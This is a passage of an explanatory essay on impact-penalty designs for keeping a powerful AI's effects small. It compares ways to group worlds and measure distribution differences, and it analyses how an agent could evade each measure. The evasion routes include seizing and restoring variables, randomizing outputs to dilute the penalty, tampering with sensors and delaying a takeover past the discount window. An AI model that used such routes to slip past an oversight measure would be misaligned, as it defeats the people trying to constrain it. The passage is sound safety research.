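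Then the agent discovers that, through gravity, every particle it moves pulls on every other particle its influence can reach. In *AI Alignment*, a transcript from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky estimates that his own hand accelerates the moon by roughly 10⁻³⁰ metres per second squared. The penalty counts every disturbed event regardless of how small the disturbance is, so "every action is penalized the same amount". Arbital describes a quantum version, in which the AI realises that each of its possible acts leads to a set of physical configurations that does not overlap with the set any other act would produce. In either version, the AI may pass all its tests during training, and the penalty may fail only after the AI has become too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

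Yudkowsky's example is a thought experiment, and it applies to a penalty that the agent computes using whatever model it currently has. A crude model groups worlds by accident, because it lacks the details that would tell them apart. Armstrong similarly assumed in a 2012 post that an AI could not track every particle and would fall back on averages such as temperature and pressure, which he called "a kind of implicit coarse graining". Yudkowsky's example shows the risk of depending on the agent's ignorance. If the designers write the groups into R themselves, the groups remain after the agent learns about gravity, although the agent still has to locate the chosen variables in its new model. If accidental groups disappeared, operators who can inspect R would see a small plan and an enormous one suddenly carry the same penalty, but this warning might come too late.

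Yudkowsky next tried measuring how far each particle moves instead of whether it moves at all. Nudging the moon is then penalized much less than causing a flood. Arjovsky and Bottou likewise wanted a softer measure that accounts for the distance between images. For an AI, such a measure needs a definition of distance that still makes sense when the agent switches from modeling the world as atoms to modeling it as quarks or quantum fields. The Arbital article assumes for the sake of argument that someone could supply one, but notes that this is far from trivial.

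### The agent's name and the agent's traces

Complete worlds with and without the agent differ for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. They differ logically because a complete description includes whether the agent ran. This is why the distance is 1 in the market example, which contains no physics. They also differ physically because small differences spread. Armstrong remarked that if the plant in his back garden had been a different species, the atoms in the sun would be in different positions within eight minutes. The atoms' positions would differ even if no description of the world mentioned the plant.

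The distinction helps explain an argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky in the comments on the 2012 post. Christiano proposed sealing the AI in a box, averaging over everything that might be happening inside it, and comparing only the world outside over the next hour. This removes the logical difference, because the comparison no longer includes the machine. Yudkowsky replied that the switching of the machine's transistors would still have growing effects outside the box, which is the physical difference. Christiano answered that these effects would hardly change the AI's own estimate of the probability of any particular event, so they would add little to R. Whether he is right depends on how much the AI can predict. Naiff and Goel divide the physical problem further, into rearrangements of atoms that nobody cares about, which coarse-graining can remove, and chaotic effects on things that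 people do care about, such as the weather, which can remain after coarse-graining.

Butucea and colleagues also prove that replacing each state with a function of it, such as the group it belongs to, never increases an f-divergence. Grouping worlds can therefore only lower R or leave it unchanged. To bring the total variation distance below 1, at least one group must have a nonzero probability both with and without the agent. If a designer groups worlds by the contents of the computer's log, almost every group will still have a nonzero probability only with the agent or only without it. Groups can also be too broad. If one group contained all four worlds of the market example, R would be 0 for the manipulative agent too.

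## Grouping worlds by chosen variables

A useful grouping falls between putting all worlds in one group and giving each world its own. Armstrong and Levinstein group worlds by listing features that should be much the same whether or not the agent runs. Two worlds are in the same group if they match on every listed feature.

### From variables to cells

A variable here is any question about a world that has a definite answer, such as what the air pressure is in Dhaka at noon on 1 March. The designer can use variables with only a few possible values as they are. Air pressure is continuous, so the designer divides it into ranges, for instance below 1,000 hectopascals, 1,000 to 1,010, and above 1,010.

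The *world vector* of a world w, written V_w, is the list of values that the chosen variables take in w. Suppose the designer picks two variables: whether the market rises, and which of the three ranges contains the pressure in Dhaka. One possible world vector is (rises, 1,000 to 1,010). Two worlds v and w are equivalent if V_v = V_w, even if they differ in other ways, such as whether the agent ran. All the worlds that share a world vector form a *cell*. The first variable has two possible values and the second has three, so there are six cells, and every world belongs to exactly one.

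P(V_w | X) is the probability, given X, that the variables take the values they have in w. To calculate it, we add up the probabilities of all the worlds in w's cell. For a complete world, either P(w | X) or P(w | not-X) is always zero. But a cell can contain some worlds where the agent ran and some where it did not, so both of its probabilities can be above zero. "The agent made no difference" then becomes an equation that can be true:

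P(V_w | X) = P(V_w | not-X).

The comparison is informative as long as the values in V_w are possible both with and without the agent.

Fixed ranges matter because similarity alone does not produce separate groups. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong grouped worlds with "very similar" measurements, but a pressure of 1,000 is very similar to 1,001, which is very similar to 1,002, and enough such steps connect a cyclone to a calm day. Fixed ranges break this chain, though they put 1,009.9 and 1,010.1 in different cells. Ranges can also be too wide, since a single range from 900 to 1,050 would put the cyclone and the calm day in the same cell. Narrow ranges cause fewer problems than one might expect. If the agent's forecasts with and without itself are nearly the same smooth curve, the distance between them stays small however finely the designer divides the pressure scale.

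Worlds have to match on every variable to share a cell. In the comments on his post, Armstrong considered two worlds with the same share prices, air pressure and volume of sewage in London, but with more metal in the upper atmosphere of one. He wanted to treat them as no more alike than worlds that differ on every variable, because the metal might be the only sign of an AI's machinery. He compared discounting a single mismatch to a guard reporting that no camera has seen an intruder, "except for camera 5, which is broken for some reason".

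For a similar reason, the list should cover many dates. An agent could seize the world's factories and later put everything back, and variables for the final day alone would not show the seizure. If the list also includes the same quantities for every day in between, the vector changes if the seizure affects any of them on any of those days.

### The market example after grouping

The earlier market example had four complete worlds. If the designer drops "the agent ran" and keeps only the market, two cells remain.

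| Cell | Given not-X | Given X, harmless agent | Given X, manipulative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rises | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Market does not rise | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

The total variation distance for the harmless agent is now

½ (0.02 + 0.02) = 0.02,

and for the manipulative agent it is

½ (0.49 + 0.49) = 0.49.

Both distances were 1 before the grouping.

They fell because differences of opposite sign cancel inside a cell. For the harmless agent, the world where the agent runs and the market rises is 0.52 more probable given X, and the world where the agent does not run and the market rises is 0.50 less probable. As separate worlds they add 1.02 to the sum of absolute differences, but in a shared cell they add only 0.02. A cell's difference is the sum of its worlds' signed differences, and the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so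 grouping can lower the total variation distance but never raise it. If all the differences inside each cell have the same sign, the distance stays the same.

Conversely, adding a variable splits cells, which either raises the total variation distance or leaves it unchanged, so it never makes an agent look less intrusive. This does not hold for every distance formula. For example, the largest probability gap for any single cell can shrink when that cell splits.

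The penalty can now influence what the agent does. Suppose the agent has to write an accurate market forecast for a client, and take the following figures as invented. An honest forecast succeeds with probability 0.95 and slightly affects the market, so its R is 0.02. Manipulating the market to make the forecast come true succeeds with probability 0.99 and has an R of 0.49. The honest plan scores 0.95 − 0.02μ, the manipulative plan scores 0.99 − 0.49μ, and doing nothing scores 0. The honest plan scores highest for any μ between about 0.09 and 47.5.

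If the task is to make the market rise, however, grouping does not make the agent choose the harmless plan. Each plan's gain over doing nothing now equals its R, so the agent manipulates the market if μ is below 1 and does nothing if μ is above 1. The task is to change the same variable that the penalty protects, so the designer would need to allow for the requested change.

### Twenty billion questions

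If one market were the only variable measured, an agent could change everything else freely. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore propose measuring a very large number of variables, and call their proposal "twenty billion questions", after the parlour game twenty questions. Their examples are the air pressure in Dhaka, the average brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io, and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The 2012 version was called "twenty (million) questions", and its examples included the GDP of every country, the price of a ticket to a travelling circus, the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries, and the number of funny cat pictures viewed each minute.

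These variables are on the list because a powerful AI would find it hard to take over the world without disturbing some of them, even though few people care about most of them for their own sake. Armstrong and Levinstein picture the limits on the variables as a box around the point that represents the world without the AI. The AI has to stay inside the box, and they hope the box lies entirely within the region of safe outcomes. Each new variable leaves the AI less room.

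The variables must be diverse as well as numerous. Suppose each variable has a 0.1% chance of registering a particular kind of takeover. If the chances are independent, a thousand variables give a 63% chance that at least one registers it, and ten thousand give more than 99.99%. But if all ten thousand are share prices from a single exchange, they may all fail to register it for the same reason, and the chance that at least one registers it could still be close to 0.1%.

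Even a low chance of detection may be enough to deter a takeover, because the cap on u limits what the AI could gain from one. Suppose a takeover would add only 0.01 to u and μ is 1. If the takeover has a 2% chance of giving some variable a value that it would almost never have otherwise, the total variation distance is at least about 0.02, and the penalty outweighs the gain. Armstrong made the same argument without figures in a 2012 post, where he wrote that an AI is more likely to decide that the risk isn't worth it as the number of measurements grows.

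It also doesn't matter who causes a change. Some later measures penalize an agent for changes in its own ability to achieve various goals. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent could evade one such measure, which penalizes gains in ability, by building a second agent or persuading a person to act for it. But a variable such as a country's steel output changes the same way whoever takes over the steelworks. Naiff and Goel add that a more powerful agent can still do more damage within the limits of the twenty billion questions, although they expect this to weaken the measure less than it weakens some alternatives.

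Each new variable multiplies the number of cells by the number of values that variable can have, so the number of cells grows exponentially. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million cells, and 266 give more cells than there are atoms in the observable universe, by the usual rough estimate of 10⁸⁰. A million variables with ten ranges each would give 10^1,000,000 cells. Armstrong and Levinstein infer that it should also become harder fairly rapidly for the AI to find an unintended high-impact plan, because the plan has to satisfy every constraint at once.

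The inference seems weaker than the numbers make it look. The number of cells is the number of combinations the list can express, most of which would never occur. How hard it is to keep the variables near their usual values depends on how independent they are, and a single action may control many of them. Armstrong and Levinstein rely on the AI's own estimate of R, but they do not explain how it would estimate a difference between two distributions over so many cells.

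### Choosing the variables

The AI's own electricity use shows as reliably as the computer's log whether the agent ran, so adding it to the list of variables would bring the total variation distance back to 1. Armstrong and Levinstein exclude it but would allow the whole county's electricity use, if the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from random variation.

How much the AI changes the distribution of the county's electricity demand depends on how much power it draws. Suppose demand follows a normal curve around 500 megawatts, with a standard deviation of 20. An AI that draws 0.1 megawatts shifts the curve by 0.005 standard deviations, and the total variation distance is about 0.002. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts shifts it by five standard deviations, and the distance is about 0.99, which is nearly as bad as including the AI's own meter among the variables. The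 designer would then have to use the demand of a much larger region.

Small independent shifts also add up. Their combined effect grows with the square root of their number, so a million variables that each shift by 0.005 standard deviations are together equivalent to one variable shifting by five. The total variation distance is again about 0.99, although no single variable has changed noticeably. A list long enough to catch a takeover may therefore also be long enough to detect a harmless run. Armstrong and Levinstein hope the universe will be "roughly" unchanged on large-scale matters, but rough similarity may not be enough with billions of variables. How serious the problem is depends on the formula for R and on whether the agent can predict which way each variable will shift.

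In the 2012 comments, Armstrong asked for many variables that respond unpredictably to small disturbances but somewhat predictably to large ones, and that would be likely to register an AI's misbehaviour. A share index roughly fits these criteria. Countless small events affect it, but usually nobody can say in which direction, so a forecast of the index should be the same with or without a harmless run of the AI. If an AI seized the steel industry, the direction in which the index moved would be easier to predict.

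Armstrong also described a case where the index fails. Suppose the company that built the AI is about to sell shares to the public, and the results of the AI's first test will appear just before the sale. The AI can then predict how the Dow Jones average will react to a successful test. It expects a large difference between X and not-X, and avoids the penalty by producing no output. He suggested that the volatility of the average might be harder to predict than its level.

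The examples so far meet these criteria to very different degrees.

| Variable | Effect of a harmless run | Effect of a takeover of heavy industry | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's own electricity use | Always changes | Changes | Exclude |
| The county's electricity use | Negligible if the machine is small | Probably a large change, if the county has industry | Keep |
| Shanghai closing numbers | Usually unpredictable | Probably a predictable change | Keep |
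| Rotational speed of Io | None worth measuring | None until the AI's machines reach Jupiter | Of little use |

Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and then set the variables to whatever values it wanted. The list therefore has to include variables that would show the AI's influence before it makes sweeping changes. Io is a poor choice because by the time an AI was interfering with Jupiter's moons, it would be too late.

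The criteria also rely on dangerous acts being large disturbances. A few grams of an engineered virus would be a small disturbance on the day of its release, and the variables most likely to register it, such as hospital admissions, might not change for weeks. Armstrong called his requirements a "tall order". He worried mainly that there might not be enough suitable variables to cover all the ways an AI could misbehave.

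The 2012 post mentions two problems that a poor choice of variables can cause. It can put worlds that people would find very different into one cell, which lets the agent turn one into the other without a penalty. It can also separate worlds that people would regard as practically identical, so that the agent incurs a penalty for changes that don't matter. Judging which differences matter may require some knowledge of human values.

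### Why rough definitions may be enough

A designer can include a stock exchange in the list without defining what one is. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest defining the closing numbers of the Shanghai exchange as the signal on a particular wire. The wire might carry nothing or noise in a world without the exchange. The grouping still works, because it puts worlds with the same signal into the same cell, whether or not they contain the agent. If an AI's plan would abolish the exchange, a blank wire becomes much more probable given X than given not-X, and R rises.

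The same definition would be disastrous as a goal, because an AI told to maximize the number on the wire would have a strong reason to seize the wire. In the penalty, however, the wire is one of billions of variables, and a flaw in its definition matters only if the agent can exploit it without changing any of the others. Armstrong took a similar view of iron in the atmosphere. If "iron" turned out not to be quite what the designers thought, the variable would still be useful as long as it measured something in the atmosphere that a badly behaved AI might change.

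Naiff and Goel defend rough definitions too. In their version, each variable is a function that turns a state of the world into a number, and the agent compares the resulting list with the list for the baseline. They argue that a variable nobody cares about can stand in for one people do care about, if a significant change in the first always comes with a significant change in the second. Their example is the moon, whose disappearance would count as a high impact even for someone who didn't care about the moon itself, because of the consequences for everything else.

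Their condition prevents false alarms by requiring that a substitute change only when something important does. Safety requires the converse, that at least one variable on the list changes whenever something important does. No single substitute can guarantee this, which is another reason for having so many. Naiff and Goel also point out that the measure has to be accurate only for low-impact actions, because for other actions it only needs to steer the agent back towards low impact. Overestimating an impact makes the agent less useful but not more dangerous. Neither point applies to a rough variable that misses a change altogether.

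### Readings and the things they measure

An AI could change the signal on the wire without affecting the exchange, or affect the exchange without changing the signal. Readers of the 2012 post raised this objection. One of them used Armstrong's example of iron in the atmosphere to distinguish the actual amount of iron, a sensor's reading of it, and the AI's own estimate. This reader argued that anyone who could make an AI preserve the actual amount would already have done much of the work needed to make an AI aim to satisfy human preferences.

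Another reader added that a variable in a computer program connects to sensors, not directly to iron atoms, and that an AI could take control of the sensors or alter itself so that it believed the variable had the right value. Arbital similarly notes that an impact measure would probably refer to whatever the AI thinks is causing its sense data, so anyone who could manipulate those causes, or the AI's beliefs about them, could also distort the measure.

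Armstrong replied that physics is much easier to specify than human values. He thought he could probably define iron in a few weeks, starting from standard quantum mechanics. Defining "Earth's atmosphere" would also require a definition of position, but he considered both tasks easier than defining "love". He conceded that the method would probably fail if the AI lacked a decent picture of the world.

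The reply is convincing for iron, which can be defined as the element with 26 protons, but much less so for most of the 2012 list. GDP, circus tickets and funny cat pictures depend on human institutions and tastes, and nobody could define them in terms of particles in a few weeks. The designer can use a wire for these variables instead, but then each variable is only a reading, and the readers' objection applies. Physical variables are easier to define directly, but an AI might gain extensive control over human society before the iron in the atmosphere changed.

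Armstrong and a reader also discussed whether using a large number of measurements could make up for such weaknesses. The reader warned of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone starts optimizing for it. Armstrong answered that the law holds mostly because a typical measure is short compared with the thing it stands for, which makes the measure easier to subvert than the thing is to improve. He suggested that the designers could include more measurements than there are bits in the AI's source code, though he did not regard this as a guarantee. One objection is that a short program can contain a single instruction that covers any number of measurements, such as one to resend every sensor's old data.

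Another reader compared the approach to the Open Source Wish Project, an attempt to word wishes so carefully that they could not go wrong. Armstrong thought that a wish for immortality states the goal clearly but specifies the signs of it very poorly, whereas his list specifies the signs clearly but is vaguer about how they add up to reduced impact. He was certain he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality, but he would not know where to begin with a few million constraints drawn from every part of nature and the economy.

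The reader replied by citing computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare's remark that a design can be so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. Armstrong agreed, but said the absence of an obvious flaw had to count for something. The reader then imagined people writing the constraints and someone three standard deviations more intelligent looking for a way around them. If each attempt took a few days and had a 1% chance of success, the reader expected that person to succeed within a year. At three days per attempt, the chance of this is about 70%.

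These figures are guesses, and they assume that a failed attempt has no downside for the agent. The cap on u gives the agent less reason to keep trying, and it incurs a penalty for any plan it expects to disturb the variables. But a very capable AI might be far more than three standard deviations ahead of its designers, and it could search for loopholes in its own model of the world before doing anything that might affect the variables.

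## Measuring the difference between the two distributions

After grouping the worlds, the designer chooses a formula that combines the cells' probability gaps into a single number, R. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, this choice is separate from the choice of baseline, so the noisy wire works with any formula. But different formulas can give the same agent very different scores.

### The largest gap in any one cell

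Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using the largest gap:

R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not-X)|, taken over all worlds w.

The agent computes R as the largest absolute difference between the two probabilities of any world vector. In the market example, R is 0.02 for the harmless agent and 0.49 for the manipulative one. These values equal the total variation distances because the example has only two cells.

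With more variables, the two formulas give different results. Suppose the list has 40 independent yes-or-no variables, each with a 0.5 chance of "yes" when the agent is absent. There are then about 1.1 trillion cells, each with a probability of about 9.1 × 10⁻¹³. If the agent raises the chance of "yes" on one variable to 0.9 and leaves the other 39 unchanged, cells with a "yes" for that variable become 1.8 times as likely, and cells with a "no" become a fifth as likely. In both cases the cell's probability changes by about 7 × 10⁻¹³, so R is about 7 × 10⁻¹³. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes across all cells, is 0.4.

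The other 39 variables cause the dilution. The agent has not affected any of them, but each one halves the probability of every cell and so halves the largest gap between the two distributions. Adding variables was supposed to restrict the agent more, but with this formula, each unpredictable variable that the agent leaves alone lets it change the world more for the same measured difference.

Armstrong wanted a maximum to do the opposite. In the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, he preferred a maximum to an average because an average could hide a large deviation among many small ones. A maximum over variables would prevent that, but a maximum over cells does not, because each cell specifies all the variables at once. The total variation distance equals the largest difference in probability between the two distributions for any statement about the variables, including short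 ones such as "the first variable is yes", whose probability goes from 0.5 to 0.9.

The largest cell gap detects an agent that forces the world into very few cells. If the agent fixes all 40 variables, the probability of one cell rises from almost nothing to 1, and R is almost 1. But if it fixes 20 of them and leaves the rest to chance, the probability is spread over about a million cells. R is then about one in a million, while the total variation distance is 0.999999. An agent could deliberately keep R this low by using a random number generator to set the variables it doesn't need.

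Raising μ does not solve the problem, because the formula can also rank agents in the wrong order. An agent with a 0.1% chance of fixing all 40 variables, which otherwise changes nothing, has an R of 0.001. That is about a thousand times the R of the agent that is certain to control half of them, and no value of μ reverses that order.

Armstrong and Levinstein add that "softer" versions of the maximum could work, but they don't give one. A standard way to soften it is to raise each gap to some power, add up the results and take the corresponding root. A very high power gives nearly the maximum, and a power of 1 gives the plain sum, which is twice the total variation distance. A power of 2 gives about 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the agent that moved one variable from 0.5 to 0.9, so most of the dilution remains. Armstrong's earlier posts used the plain sum. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, for instance,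 adds up the absolute differences over all future worlds, with "some reasonable weights". In the 2012 comments, Christiano proposed the trace distance, the counterpart of total variation in quantum physics.

### Total variation with a million variables

The total variation distance measures how detectable the agent is. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent runs, and an observer who sees only the world vector has to guess whether it ran. If the distance is D, the best possible guess is right with probability (1 + D)/2. The observer can only guess at random when the distance is 0, and can be right 70% of the time when it is 0.4. The distance depends heavily on the length of the list, because small independent shifts add up.

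Suppose the agent raises the chance of "yes" from 0.500 to 0.501 on each of a million independent yes-or-no variables. The expected number of "yes" answers rises by 1,000, or two standard deviations. The distance between the two distributions is then about 0.68, and the observer guesses correctly 84% of the time.

| Variables, each moved from 0.500 to 0.501 | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
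| 100 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.68 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.00 |

If a harmless run scores 0.68, a takeover can score at most 0.32 more. With a hundred million variables, the two get practically the same penalty, which is the same problem as with comparing complete worlds. With twenty billion variables, the agent would have to keep each shift below about one in a million to keep the distance under 0.1.

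The calculation assumes that the variables are independent and that the agent can predict which way each will move. Real variables are often correlated. If the million variables were split into blocks of a thousand, and all the variables in a block always had the same value, the distance would fall from 0.68 to about 0.025. But the list would then effectively contain only a thousand different variables, so a takeover would also be less likely to show up in it.

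### Checking the variables separately

A designer could try to avoid both problems by comparing one variable at a time and taking the largest gap. The agent that moved one variable to 0.9 would then score 0.4, regardless of how many other variables were on the list, and the agent that moved a million variables by 0.001 each would score 0.001. This measure is closer than the cell formula to Armstrong and Levinstein's picture of a box around the no-agent world, with limits on each variable.

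Naiff and Goel give a related measure, the expected value of the largest difference on any feature. The features need a common scale, since otherwise a change of 30 points in a share index would outweigh a change of 20 hectopascals in air pressure just because 30 is a larger number. The measure also subtracts outcomes instead of probabilities, which matters for chaotic systems.

Checking each variable separately misses changes in how the variables relate to one another. Suppose two newspapers each have an even chance of endorsing the government at the next election, and decide independently. An agent then gains control of both and tosses a coin to choose which side they will both endorse.

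| Endorsements | Given not-X | Given X |
|---|---|---|
| Both papers back the government | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Only the first paper does | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only the second paper does | 0.25 | 0 |
| Neither does | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Each paper still backs the government with probability 0.5, so checking either paper alone shows no change. For both papers together, the total variation distance over the four cells is ½ (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5. If the agent made 40 independent newspapers follow a single coin toss, the distance for all 40 together would be almost 1, while the distance for each newspaper alone would still be 0.

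Checking every pair would detect the agent's effect on the newspapers but would miss patterns that appear only when three variables are considered together. For example, an agent could let two papers decide freely and make a third back the government exactly when the other two disagree. Every pair of papers then looks independent, but the distance for all three is again 0.5. The number of checks also grows quickly, since a million variables form about 500 billion pairs and more than 10¹⁷ groups of three.

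One possible compromise is to measure total variation within groups of perhaps a hundred variables and use the largest result. The harmless agent in the table above would score about 0.008, and the agent that controls both newspapers would score 0.5 as long as some group contained both papers. The designer would have to choose the groups carefully, because a random group of a hundred from a million variables would contain both papers only about once in 100 million draws. An agent that knew the groups could also look for patterns that span more than one group.

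### The largest difference at any moment

Armstrong worried that an AI might "grab the world with nanotech" and then rearrange it to keep the penalty small. In the 2012 comments, he therefore also proposed measuring the difference at every moment and using the largest value, so that nothing the AI did later could reduce the penalty for the seizure.

Averaging the difference over time can penalize a harmless AI more than one that takes over. Suppose an AI takes over in one week, with a difference of 0.9, and then restores nearly everything, so that the difference is 0.01 in each of the other 99 weeks. Its average is about 0.019, slightly lower than that of a harmless AI with a steady difference of 0.02. Using the maximum instead gives the first AI a score of 0.9 and the harmless one 0.02.

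With the maximum, however, an agent that has already caused a large difference can cause more of the same size without increasing R. The maximum also compares each date separately, so it can miss patterns across dates, just as separate checks miss the newspapers. If a market normally rises or falls at random each day, and an agent makes it repeat the previous day's movement, the odds on any given day remain even, but comparing whole ten-day histories would give a distance of about 0.998.

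Another objection, from a reader of the 2012 post, was that the world in 100 million years will look very different even if everything goes well, because people will have used the AI for something. The maximum difference over all time would therefore be very high whatever the AI does now, so the penalty would not distinguish between plans. The reader suggested multiplying the difference at time t by e⁻ᵗ, so that later differences count for less.

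This weighting works for the distant future but gives the agent a reason to delay. If t is measured in decades, a complete takeover after 46 years has a weight of about 0.01. With μ equal to 1, an agent would accept that penalty to gain slightly more than 0.01 in u, provided that its preparations did not show up earlier. A slower decay would give more weight to the takeover, but also to the ordinary consequences of having a useful AI.

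A fixed end date has the same drawback, but more severely. Christiano's proposal to compare only the next hour ignores everything afterwards, and he acknowledged that an AI could send out machines that wait until the hour is over before acting. He thought this would be hard to do without some predictable effect on the world outside the box during the hour, especially if the operators destroyed its contents before the hour ended.

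The comparison also needs a starting point. In the 2013 paperclip experiment, the bomb explodes after one hour and the comparison begins after two, so the AI can change the inside of the box in the meantime. Armstrong suggested measuring the two hours either by a clock at rest with the box or by the time that would pass for a traveller leaving it. He also allowed for comparing, during the experiment, everything in the universe except the box and the surrounding gas. This seems safer because it would also detect a change outside the box that the AI made and reversed within the two hours.

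### Counting how far the world has moved

The total variation distance depends on how much probability moves between cells and ignores how different the cells are. A plan whose only effect is a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation has a distance of 0.001, the same as moving a market's chance of rising from 0.500 to 0.501. A reader of *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* objected that a measure based on the overlap between distributions could give a low R to a small chance of a huge impact. Armstrong told another reader that R was meant to measure how much the AI's expectations change, not whether the world differs vastly or slightly.

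The *earth mover's distance* takes size into account. It treats probability as piles of earth. The work needed to move some of the earth is the amount moved multiplied by how far it travels, and the distance between two distributions is the least total work needed to turn one set of piles into the other.

Suppose that without the agent, a country's steel output next year is equally likely to be 10 or 11 million tonnes. With a modest agent, it is equally likely to be 11 or 12. With an agent that takes over the industry, it is equally likely to be 11 or 50.

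| Agent | Probabilities given X | Total variation distance | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 0.5 at 11, 0.5 at 12 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Takes over the industry | 0.5 at 11, 0.5 at 50 | 0.5 | 20 |

In both cases, the plan that minimizes probability times distance moved leaves the probability at 11 in place and moves the probability of 0.5 at 10. This 0.5 moves two units for the modest agent, for a total of 0.5 × 2 = 1, and 40 units for the other agent, for a total of 0.5 × 40 = 20.

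To use the earth mover's distance, the designer has to specify how far apart any two worlds are. If worlds in the same cell are at distance 0 and all other pairs are at distance 1, the earth mover's distance equals the total variation distance over the cells. Coarse-graining with total variation is therefore a special case that treats every difference between cells as equally serious.

With a suitable distance, the method also works on complete worlds. In the market example, suppose that a difference in how the market moves adds 1 to the distance between two worlds, and a difference in whether the agent ran adds 0.01. The harmless agent then scores 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.03, and the manipulative agent scores 0.01 + 0.49 = 0.50. The total variation distance over the same four worlds was 1 for both agents.

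Defining distance as the number of variables on which two worlds disagree brings back the problem of small shifts. The agent that moved one variable from 0.5 to 0.9 has an earth mover's distance of 0.4, while the agent that moved a million variables by 0.001 each has a distance of 1,000. Giving catastrophes a very large distance would catch a plan with a small chance of one, but Arbital's warning about unlimited penalties applies here too.

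One reader of the 2012 post proposed a similar count for Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose squares turn on and off according to fixed rules. An AI would control a 5-by-5 region, and its impact would be the number of squares that differ between the futures with and without it. Armstrong replied that this might work in theory but could be too chaotic to be much use. SafeLife, a later set of test environments based on the game, scores side effects with the earth mover's distance.

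### How much the switch event tells an observer

Armstrong and Levinstein also describe measures that do not divide worlds into cells. One starts from the idea that if an AI has a low impact, learning that someone switched it on should be no more informative about the future than learning some other ordinary fact.

To turn this into a number, they take a large set of utility functions, each representing something that somebody might care about, and a large set of facts that could be true with or without the AI. The penalty is

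R = max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not-X)|,

where E is the expected value, u′ is any utility function in the set and S is any selection of the facts. R is small only if switching on the AI makes little expected difference to every one of the utility functions, whatever else an observer knows.

Conditioning on facts reveals differences that separate checks miss. Suppose u′ is 1 if the second newspaper backs the government and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 0.5 both with and without the agent. But if S includes the fact that the first newspaper backs the government, the expected value is 1 given X and 0.5 given not-X, so R is at least 0.5.

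The formula can make a harmless agent look dangerous because it takes the maximum over every selection of facts, so a difference that appears only in very unusual circumstances counts as much as one that is almost certain. The utility functions also need a common scale, because multiplying one of them by a thousand multiplies its difference by a thousand. The designer must also leave out any utility function that depends directly on whether the AI ran, for the same reason that the AI's electricity meter could not be one of the variables.

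Armstrong and Levinstein suggest building the set of utility functions by asking the AI or another superintelligence to choose a class that probably includes everything humans might want, then adding other functions in case of weaknesses nobody has thought of. This avoids having to work out which human values are correct. But if the AI being restrained chooses the class, that AI helps define the penalty meant to restrain it.

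Armstrong's 2012 version compared X with the AI's existing evidence. The evidence should be much more informative about the future than X, but he found this hard to measure. A single piece of evidence can add almost nothing if it repeats what the AI already knows, as with one more funny cat video after twenty trillion others. If the AI compresses its evidence to remove the repetition, every remaining piece seems equally informative, including trivial ones.

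Armstrong thought it might be more rewarding to check whether X changes which facts are important. If nobody builds an AI in the next year, who becomes the next US president matters more than whether a complicated pattern of lights and sounds could take control of a human mind. If a superintelligent AI is trying to take over, the order is probably reversed. To avoid a penalty, the AI would have to take over using only facts that were going to matter anyway, and in the right proportions. Armstrong considered this an immense challenge even for a superintelligence. In a post a year later, he still called the evidence approach the most promising of his ideas, although the formula he gave there was the summed difference in probabilities.

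### How much evidence reveals the agent

Another measure is how hard it would be to detect the AI afterwards. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine a person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no record. If we had a partial description of this person and could not determine from all the evidence available today whether they had existed, their impact was probably very low. The description has to be suitable. Nobody can tell whether there was a killer called Jack the Ripper with exactly 100,000 hairs on his head at midnight on 1 January 1888, but that does not mean the killer had no impact.

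An ideal observer with all the data might always detect the AI, so Armstrong and Levinstein ask how much of the data the observer would need. They give the observer a random share ρ of it and find the smallest ρ at which the observed data are expected to be more than ten times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, a threshold they acknowledge is somewhat arbitrary. This ρ is tiny for an AI that reorganises the world, because such an AI leaves traces everywhere, but may be close to 1 for an AI that changes little.

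The paper calls this share R. It cannot be used directly as the penalty in U = u − μR because it grows as the impact shrinks, so an agent that subtracted it would do better by making itself conspicuous. The designer has to invert R first, and the choice of inversion matters. The table uses a million independent yes-or-no variables, all with even odds when the agent is absent and all shifted by the same amount when it runs. The average ratio is calculated in the world where the agent runs.

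| Chance of "yes" given X | Share of data needed, ρ | 1 − ρ | 1/ρ | −log₁₀ ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.7 | 0.24 |
| 0.51 | 0.0058 | 0.994 | 174 | 2.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.000059 | 0.99994 | about 17,000 | 4.2 |

Subtracting ρ from 1 gives almost the same penalty for a shift to 0.51 as for a shift to 0.6. Dividing by ρ distinguishes the two shifts, but ρ can be very close to zero. Yudkowsky was alarmed by the same problem with the denominator in the penalty on the whiteboard. A logarithmic penalty grows more slowly and seems the most reasonable of the three.

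Averaging the ratio also allows one unlikely trace to dominate the result if it would almost never occur without the agent. For example, if the agent has a 0.1% chance of leaving a trace that otherwise has a probability of one in 100 million, the ratio is 100,000. That trace alone adds 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 to the average, well above the threshold of ten. The measure would then count the agent as detected from a modest sample, although the trace will probably never appear. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio would make the measure less sensitive to such cases.

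The number of traces a change leaves is also an imperfect guide to how much the change matters. An AI that slightly changed the colour of every street lamp would be easy to detect from a small sample. An AI that secretly killed one person might leave evidence in only a few places, and a random sample would probably miss the killing at least until its consequences had spread.

### The shape of the distributions

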